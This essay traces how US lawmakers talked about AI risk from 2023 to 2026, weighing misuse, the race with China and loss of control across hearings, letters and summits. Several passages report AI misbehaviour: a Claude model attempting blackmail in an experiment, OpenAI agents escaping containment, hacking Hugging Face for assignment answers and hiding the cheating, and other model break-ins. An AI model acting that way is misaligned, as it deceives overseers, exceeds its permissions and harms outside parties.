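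Most of the other senators talked about more immediate harms. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in her state, and it directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about songwriters and had obtained an imitation Garth Brooks song. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about people who use AI in languages other than English, and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, warned Altman to get "way ahead" of the dangers to children. At least six of the 13 senators present cited social media as a mistake not to repeat.

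Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb". By the end he had listed lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections, and he asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list included no risks that the AI itself might pose.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used the grimmest language. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to "kill all of us", and painfully. This fits the misuse frame, because people would do the killing, and is its most extreme form. He also asked the witnesses to assume that Congress didn't understand AI and might damage it by rushing to regulate.

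Views on remedies didn't follow party lines. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wanted an agency that would license AI tools and could shut a company down by revoking its license. He compared it to the commission that licenses nuclear power plants. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, also wanted an agency, and so did Altman, though he had changed his position on government approval by the time he testified in 2025. Hawley thought companies would capture any such agency and preferred to let people sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientists.

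In May 2023, a Republican pressed witnesses about a pause and two Democrats dismissed the idea, a split that a reader in 2026 might not expect. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't give the witnesses time to develop safety standards, though he stopped short of endorsing one. Cory Booker of New Jersey said "Nobody's pausing." Blumenthal said that "the world won't wait" and argued that a pause was dangerous because adversaries abroad were moving ahead.

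### The word "extinction" arrives

Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Representative Ted Lieu signed it, along with Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many leading researchers.

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on July 25. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of that second *Oversight of A.I.* hearing (2024), he speaks of "potentially even human extinction" and of AI that resists being turned off or starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. Ten weeks earlier, he had suggested that a threat to humanity's existence might mean unemployment. This is conversion, though he kept his earlier concern about jobs. "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs",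 he said, and he again called job losses potentially one of the worst nightmares.

The May 30 statement probably helped, since he noted that many experts besides his witnesses had raised the existential threat. He also said that people in Connecticut and around the country kept telling him AI was "scary", and that he had read the testimony of that day's witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were a more worried panel than the one in May. But late in the May hearing, after referring to their private conversations, he had already told Altman that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Part of the change may therefore have been in what he was willing to stress in public.

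Hawley had read the same news and heard from the same witnesses as Blumenthal, but his language hardly changed, so expert warnings alone don't explain the change in Blumenthal's. In July Hawley's priorities were "workers; kids; consumers; and national security". He called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI the "true nightmare". Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years, and AI fitted easily into that criticism. But Blumenthal also had a long record on consumer protection, so their records don't fully explain the difference.

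Amodei described short-term risks such as bias, medium-term risks of misuse, and, last, the long-term risk of losing control of AI that became truly autonomous. He spent his opening statement on misuse. His main example was that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Blumenthal spoke before Amodei, and his opening statement also gave a two-year timeline for biological dangers, which he credited to the witnesses' written testimony. Because he named his source, this is a clearer case than most of a senator borrowing from witnesses.

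### Schumer's closed forums

The Senate's leaders wanted to move faster than committees usually do. On June 21, 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, announced the SAFE Innovation framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (he mostly meant democratic ones) and explainability, and innovation was the guiding aim. The framework let him mention China, lost jobs, bias and elections in one speech without ranking them.

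Instead of ordinary hearings, Schumer planned a series of AI Insight Forums, where executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates would talk to senators in private. The first took place on September 13. Two Senate subcommittees had held public hearings on AI the day before (Miller, 2023, *Transcript: US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.*). At one of them, Blumenthal presented a legislative plan he had written with Hawley. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation", he said, in remarks released by his office.

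Schumer held nine forums that fall, including one in December on "doomsday scenarios". He closed them to the press and the public, and senators mostly listened. Hawley refused to attend the first, which he compared to a cocktail party for the big technology companies. Privacy may have made the discussions franker, but much of the Senate leaders' work left no transcript during the months when the Senate gave AI the most attention. Participants' written statements survive, but there is no public record of senators' questions to compare with the hearings.

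In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, then published a policy document. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. The four senators had listened to a session about doomsday and did not ignore it, but they organized their proposals around growth, placing innovation first among eight topics and safeguarding against AI risks seventh.

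Heinrich took up growth again on June 4, 2024, when he and David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, led a Joint Economic Committee hearing. *Joint Hearing on "Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth"* (Miller, 2024) lists topics ranging from automating healthcare paperwork to training models on the Department of Energy's scientific data. An economic committee would naturally ask about growth, so this hearing doesn't show that senators had stopped worrying about AI risk.

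### What one reader found in six hearings

Blumenthal's subcommittee held four more hearings in the series, the last in September 2024. Leach's analysis covers all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. Then she went through the testimony statement by statement, usually about three lines at a time, grouped the statements into themes and noted the assumptions that speakers shared.

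She found three assumptions. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits, which speakers mostly placed in the future. Russell estimated the cash value of general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second was that nobody can stop AI's development. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building technology that carries American values. In her reading, these assumptions led senators to treat present harms as an acceptable tradeoff, and limits on the industry as impractical or un-American.

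Her table of witnesses is the strongest part of the case. Eight of the 21 were listed only as working for technology companies. Two more worked in both industry and academia, and three had previously worked in the industry. The rest were mainly academics and people from the media business, plus one state official. No witness represented a labor union, a consumer group or a civil rights organization, although at the first hearing Blumenthal had called job losses his biggest nightmare. A member of the Alphabet Workers Union did send a letter, which was included in the appendix.

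But Leach also writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", which doesn't match her own count of 21. Ten of 21 would be slightly under half. People with industry experience also had differing interests. The last hearing featured former insiders such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticize how AI companies handle safety.

The themes depend on one person's reading. Leach reports no second coder and no count of how often each assumption appeared, so her quotations show that senators voiced these ideas but not that the ideas dominated. A second reader might well have disagreed with her about the theme of inevitability. Leach argues that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting companies' power. He did reject a pause, but he also opened the first hearing by proposing to ban some uses of AI and the second by proposing licenses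 for high-risk development. Graham's proposal for a revocable license is also hard to reconcile with a belief that government can do nothing.

The timing counts against her claim that senators took up AI nationalism from industry. Cruz had warned about China in 2016, when Altman's company was a year old, so the witnesses can't have introduced the idea to the Senate. They may have encouraged it, though. Altman said in his opening statement that American leadership was critical, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, spoke later that day about countering Chinese values.

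### The common ground at the end of 2024

The House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence published its own report on December 17, 2024. Its 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lieu, agreed on 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The report covered the government's own use of AI, where the dangers include biased decisions and poor protection of citizens' data. It also had chapters on preemption of state law, data privacy, national security, civil rights, jobs, faked content and energy. None of the 15 chapters was about losing control of AI, even though one of the task force's two leaders had signed the statement on extinction. Reports that need the agreement of 24 members tend to leave out dangers that only a few of them fear. The task force also favored acting in small steps and relying on existing regulators, whereas Graham and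 Welch had wanted a new licensing agency.

The views the two parties shared at this point are the baseline for measuring later changes. Members of both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they didn't treat the race as a reason to drop safety rules altogether. Both worried about jobs, children, privacy, fraud and elections, and many regretted how little Congress had done about social media. Democrats talked more about bias. A few members of each party could imagine a catastrophe, but hardly anyone made loss of control their main subject. Some members of both parties wanted new federal rules, though they disagreed about what kind.

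This account comes mostly from members of Congress who chose to work on AI, and they may have been more bipartisan than their colleagues. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Five months later, the task force's 12 Republicans still signed a joint report with the Democrats.

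## Did rivalry with China turn the talk from safety to winning in 2025?

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet on the new order, said he was keeping his promise to revoke "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". Senators in 2023 had used the word "dangerous" for the technology itself.

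Neither document mentions China. Both are full of American leadership and dominance, but the obstacle they describe is the previous administration.

### DeepSeek and the "wake-up call"

The discussion shifted to China a week later. DeepSeek had released R1 on inauguration day, but few people in Washington noticed until the company's chatbot became the most downloaded free app the following weekend, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025) recounts. On Monday, January 27, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" but also thought it was good that Chinese companies had found a cheaper method.

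Chuck Schumer, by then Senate minority leader, sounded more alarmed than the president. On Monday he repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment" on the Senate floor, according to the Congressional Record. The next day he said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", in a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said that R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China were first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In 2023 he had convened a forum on doomsday scenarios, but the danger he described in this speech was that China might get AGI first.

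Members of both parties were alarmed by DeepSeek and looked for ways to hold China back, but they had no common plan (NOTUS, *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*). Congressional offices and federal agencies did ban their staff from using DeepSeek. On January 30, the law firm Mintz (2025) saw no sign that the new Congress would speed up its work on AI. Some analysts thought the reaction was excessive. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejects the comparison to Sputnik, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* notes suspicions that the company had used more money and computing power than it admitted.

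### Vance in Paris

On February 11, Vice President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

Vance spent much of the speech on Europe, complaining about the European Union's rules on online content and its privacy law. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect their position. He also told the audience not to become partners with authoritarian regimes that export subsidized cameras and 5G equipment, a fairly clear reference to China. But the speech mostly used the innovation frame, and the competition frame was secondary.

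More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Supporters welcomed the change of direction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, praises Vance's speech for rejecting "precautionary" regulation, meaning rules that restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm.

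### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Ted Cruz, the new chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, combined the two frames on May 8 at a hearing he titled "Winning the AI Race". "America has to beat China in the AI race", he said in his opening statement, transcribed in Lima-Strong's *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025). He then presented a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe". Even voluntary technical standards worried him, because he thought "standards" was often a code word for regulation.

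Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to win against China. "I'm all for winning," she said, and gave that as the reason Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chipmaking and research. She wanted more research funding, federal technical standards, and chip exports with checks to keep the chips out of China. The race is again the main theme of her side's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Cantwell and Cruz had also jointly opposed a Biden administration rule limiting exports of AI chips to many countries.

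Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he supported an agency to license powerful models. In 2025, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if the government had to approve models in advance. "I think that would be disastrous", Altman said. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

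But Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether Altman thought companies could regulate themselves. Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. Schatz accepted that there was a race and said "we need to understand what we're racing for", meaning American values as well as sales.

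### How delay becomes the danger

Suppose a company has finished a powerful model, and a law requires three months of safety testing before release. An official worried about the technology sees the delay as protection against what could go wrong without the tests. An official who sees AI as a race with China worries about what a Chinese company will do in those three months, and so considers the law a security risk.

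The burden of proof also changes, because anyone who proposes a rule has to show that it won't make the country lose its lead. This is hard to do when speakers disagree about what the race is and which policies would win it. At the May hearing Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the witnesses what the race was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78 percent of people live in neither China nor the United States, so he wanted to lift numerical caps on chip exports to many countries. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought energy was the key and wanted faster permits. Schumer saw AGI as the prize.

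Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the fullest critique. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, and that governments should therefore win first and regulate later. Abiri thinks this argument depends on three assumptions, all false.

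The argument assumes that a lead will last. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If rivals catch up within months, he argues, a country that gives up oversight gains very little. This is his best evidence, but users' votes on chat answers are a poor guide to which model is better at cyberattacks or research. A lead of a few months could also matter a lot if AI begins to speed up its own development.

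It also assumes that rules slow developers down substantially. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which is a rather distant comparison. At the Senate hearing, Altman gave a more direct example of rules causing delay, saying that OpenAI often releases products later in Europe because of the approval process there. But a later release in Europe doesn't necessarily mean that the model took longer to build.

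Finally, the argument assumes that winning the AI race makes a country safer even if it wins carelessly. Abiri answers that dangerous capabilities soon spread to adversaries, and he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and eventually loss of control more likely. He also disputes the idea that China doesn't regulate AI. In 2023 China dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI services, partly to help its industry, but it kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

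Those who think falling behind is the greater danger have a serious argument. In testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer (2025) of R Street said that his "worst fears came true" with R1, which competed with leading American models at lower cost, and that Alibaba announced an even stronger Chinese model days later. Smith cited Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, as an example of how hard it is to replace the first company to supply a country's network. If the same is true of AI, losing a few months could give authoritarian governments lasting influence over what people in other countries see and who watches them.

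This is a good argument against slow, general licensing, but a much less persuasive one against a short test for a specific danger. DeepSeek also doesn't support it well, because the company caught up while American developers needed no federal license to release a model. Thierer's other example, in which Alibaba overtook DeepSeek within days, suggests that a lead in AI can be very short, as Abiri argues.

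### Rivalry was already there

Rivalry with China can't by itself explain what changed in 2025, because officials had been talking about it for years. Cruz had raised it in 2016. Abiri quotes Schumer warning in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead", and Biden insisting in his January 2025 farewell address that America, not China, must lead. Both men also wanted safeguards, but those in power after Biden drew a different conclusion from the race.

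DeepSeek's R1 model did change the rivalry with China, but it came too late to explain the Trump administration's first steps on AI. A legal note reproduced by CustomsMobile confirms that Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, the day R1 came out and a week before Washington reacted to it. The Republican platform had promised to revoke the order the previous July, and GovTech reported that experts had expected it. Abiri writes that Trump's January 23 order explicitly tied deregulation to outpacing China. But that order doesn't name China, and its word "dominance" is weaker evidence of that link than he suggests.

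Control of the Senate also changed. The Altman hearing in 2023 had a Democratic chairman, and its witnesses included Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry. Cruz's four witnesses in 2025 all ran AI or chip companies. Different committees held the two hearings, so most of the contrast between them comes from who held them and who testified.

Senator Amy Klobuchar questioned Altman at both hearings. In 2023 she worried about voters getting false information. In 2025 she quoted a columnist's remark that nobody could know whether AI was leading to "heaven or hell" and asked for "some rules of the road", according to her office. She still talked about risk, even though the 2025 hearing's title was about winning a race. One senator proves little, but her case suggests that a new title and a new panel can change how a hearing sounds without changing anyone's views.

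The clearest change in language at the hearing was Altman's, though he holds no office. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), begins with OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. In person, he told Cruz he was "very inspired" by the senator's opening remarks and departed from his script to praise American innovation. "I don't want to live in Europe either", he said. Leach argued that senators had absorbed the industry's assumptions at the earlier hearings, but at this one a witness took his cue from the chairman.

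The industry's written message also changed with the government's. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google called for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Both were answering the administration's request for advice on its new AI plan, which Trump had ordered with the stated aim of dominance. The companies therefore had good reason to describe what they wanted in the new government's terms. They may still have been sincere, since Altman had told Fox Business in December 2024, a month after the election, that the United States had to lead.

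The change of government therefore explains the turn against safety rules better than rivalry with China does. The rivalry probably explains why talk of winning met so little resistance, since Democrats such as Schumer and Cantwell already used it and DeepSeek had just provided a vivid example of Chinese competition.

### When the race itself is frightening

In late June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of the discussion matched the title. But Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, also showed a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army. He said no one should release AI, whether American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Seven weeks earlier, Schatz had not thought any of his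 colleagues were proposing a condition that strict. Krishnamoorthi was also working with the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, to ban the federal government from using Chinese models.

Republicans were uneasy too. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, tried to reassure him, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

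Members of Congress combined rivalry with China and fear of AI in different ways. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, which is a reason to hurry. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country's failure, "including our own", could create something the whole world would have to deal with. That would make China a possible source of an accident as well as a rival, and building the technology first would not remove the danger. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

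One witness, Mark Beall, had given them a way to hold both ideas. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he distinguished an ordinary contest for economic and military advantage from a race to superintelligence that could end badly whoever finished first. He favored competing with China in general while talking to it about a few shared risks and ways to verify promises. Johnson then asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said they weren't yet, and compared safety features to the seat belts and airbags that help to sell cars. His company markets itself on safety, so it has an interest in that view. Another witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, thought that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down and that nobody in China was having the same conversation.

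The witnesses clearly influenced what members said, since Tokuda began by citing Beall's testimony. The best-known accounts of the hearing also come from writers who worry about advanced AI and picked out the remarks that encouraged them. Even so, several members who had come to discuss China ended up talking about losing control of AI, which they feared more, so the competition frame does not always drive out such talk.

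### From racing to talking

A month later, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". By early 2026 the phrase was routine in both parties, and politicians could use it to argue for new rules as well as for fewer. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told his colleagues that requiring some American chips to carry a location check was about "winning the AI arms race", Roll Call reported. Politicians who cite the race to present regulation as dangerous when it slows American developers can readily support regulation that slows Chinese ones.

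In September 2026 the two governments prepared for a visit to Washington by China's president, Xi Jinping. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in its development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Blumenthal had dismissed a pause in 2023, arguing that adversaries would keep moving. A mutual pause is meant to answer that objection, because neither country would fall behind if both kept their word. But it would be hard for each country to check on the other, so officials who expect China to cheat, as Senator Jim Banks does, have no reason to drop the objection.

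Trump and Xi agreed only to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*; Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling all of it "super intelligence", so a keyword search would wrongly count the White House's statement as a warning about machines far smarter than people.

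The United States and China kept competing while they talked. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the rivalry to continue. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was meanwhile tightening a ban on Chinese companies.

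Competition with China is probably still the most common reason leaders of both parties give for why AI matters, though this judgment is based on prominent statements, not a count. But they no longer treat losing to China as nearly the only danger. In May 2025, Cruz treated advance approval as a gift to China, and his witnesses agreed. By the fall of 2026, 17 senators were proposing that the US and China slow down together, and the president, who had promised dominance, was setting up a channel to warn Beijing when something went wrong.

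## Did capability news bring back talk of losing control in 2026?

*What Washington Says About AGI* found that by January 2026 few members of Congress had said anything in public that took AGI seriously, and that ideology didn't distinguish those who had from other members. One language model searched for every member's statements on AI, and another scored each member on belief in AGI, concern about existential risk and interest in competing with China. The author admits that the scores are rough, but the main findings are believable.

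By mid-September, after four pieces of news had come out, dozens of members wanted urgent action, and the president was assuring the public that AI would not destroy humanity.

| Date in 2026 | News | What officials said next | Main frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which has found thousands of serious software flaws | A senator comments the same day, a House subcommittee discusses AI nine days later, and two letters follow on May 13 | Misuse |
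| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other organizations' systems | Five senators complain of secretive rules, 19 House Democrats ask for hearings, and Bernie Sanders asks for a pause | Competition or loss of control |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases its Astra model | Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence the same day | Loss of control |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon announces that he has quit Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone | Dozens of members call for action within three days, and Donald Trump dismisses the danger | Loss of control, with competition in reply |

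### What a focusing event should do

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland gave the standard account in *After Disaster* (1997), which examined how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed what Congress discussed. He defines a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, with the harm concentrated on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials have little time to agree on an interpretation before reporters ask for one.

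Birkland's theory predicts that attention will jump after an event and that people who already wanted a new policy will present the event as proof that the old one has failed. Those who like the old policy will play the event down or blame something else. The outcome depends a good deal on who was prepared. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers came to Congress with plans for reducing the damage from the next one. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, so members talked mostly about disaster relief.

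For AI, the theory predicts a burst of attention after each shock, led by members who already have a proposal. It doesn't predict which frame they will use. The shock from DeepSeek's R1, for example, strengthened the competition frame.

### Mythos and the fear of hackers

Mythos only partly fits Birkland's definition. The announcement was sudden and pointed to serious future harm, but the model had not harmed anyone, and Anthropic presented the danger along with a plan to address it. Senator Mark Warner's statement that day was about hackers and software patches.

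On April 16, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics for a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The subcommittee may well have planned it before the announcement, but *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that many members openly worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research.

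Crane's colleagues had other concerns, and the capability announcement had not led them to talk about AI in the same way. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set limits in time and imagined looking up in ten years to find that "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" once people in his district felt the effects. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up the military's use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

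The May 13 letter to the White House's national cyber director was more uniform. Its signers, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, mostly used the misuse frame, with some use of the competition frame. According to the letter, published by the Office of Representative Latta, more than 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. The signers wanted a process for noticing sudden jumps in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research. They also listed emergencies to plan for, such as the theft of a model or the release of one without safeguards. Every emergency on the list starts with a person, a company or a foreign government rather than with an AI system acting on its own.

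But the signers included Ted Lieu and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had both raised more extreme dangers before and may still have worried about losing control of AI. A letter that needs 35 signatures tends to describe the risk in terms everyone can accept, and software flaws are easy to agree on.

Senator Jim Banks wrote alone that same day and went further. His letter, released by his office, asked how the government should test for "loss of control to AI systems themselves" and what companies should have to report if a model tried to copy itself out of their computers. So Mythos did prompt some talk of losing control, in this case from a conservative Republican who mainly wanted to beat China.

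### Models that broke out

The summer's incidents fit Birkland's definition better because they had victims. In July, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to Axios, they were looking for answers to the assignment OpenAI had given them, and they tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its own models. But the public and Congress learned of these incidents only when the companies disclosed them, and Anthropic itself hadn't noticed its own for months.

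Officials disagreed about what kind of problem this was. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on August 3 were more concerned about erratic regulation. Sen. Mark Warner's office released the letter under the headline *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A week later, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They described a model that had escaped its test environment and roamed the internet undetected for days, and called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine". They then discussed the millions of workers AI might displace.

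All 19 signers of that letter were Democrats, many of them from the party's left. Only one, Ro Khanna of California, had also signed the letter about Mythos in May. Congressional letters therefore moved from misuse to loss of control over the summer mostly because different members were signing them. Some signers may have changed their focus. Ansari had talked about war and energy in April, and Valerie Foushee's June letter had been about shootings and suicides. But signing someone else's letter is weak evidence of what a member thinks.

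Republicans took up the incidents more slowly. In the second week of September, Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about Hugging Face and announced a Senate subcommittee investigation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He wrote of "AI models going rogue" and called OpenAI's test reckless. None of the dangers he listed in 2023 came from the AI itself. The new language reflects a real change in his views, though he still directed his anger at a technology company.

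Sanders had been talking about losing control since at least April. When he called for a ban on superintelligence on September 3, he cited the Hugging Face attack and argued that the companies' own leaders had acknowledged losing control of their technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra, released that day, might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The proposal can't be a response to Jacob Coxon's warning, because Sanders made it five days before anyone in Congress had reason to have heard of Coxon.

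### Coxon's warning

Coxon had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic over the previous three years. In his September 8 post on X, he accused the companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Other Anthropic employees also backed Coxon, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as one man's grievance.

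The political reaction was much faster than after Mythos. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously," according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Most of those calling for action were Democrats, and Solender found that many of them saw AI as something to take up in 2027, if they won a majority. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority in the next Congress. Greg Landsman of Ohio thought AI was a simpler problem than the deficit, since even the industry wanted regulation.

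These members spoke mostly about urgency. Kelly's and Olszewski's sentences would suit any frame. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said on September 14 that "warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have", and asked for a classified briefing. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), he wanted it to cover the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Only the first of those topics has much to do with losing control. Lieu addressed the subject more directly, telling CNN that people must be able to turn off AI agents that go rogue, and that otherwise "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait on an island for the apocalypse.

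A bipartisan Senate bill shows how a warning about losing control of AI can become one about misuse in Congress. Anonymous sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, LaCasse writes. But in a post quoted by Semafor, Cruz described the bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which frames the danger as misuse. Cruz wasn't exactly distorting the warning, since Coxon's own examples of what AI might do included hacking infrastructure and "building extinction-level bioweapons", in an interview for WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). But his description left out the possibility that AI itself would decide to build such weapons.

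Some Democrats had doubts. The anonymous committee leader who thought Coxon was wrong also told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, called the reaction "mass panic" and argued for using existing laws.

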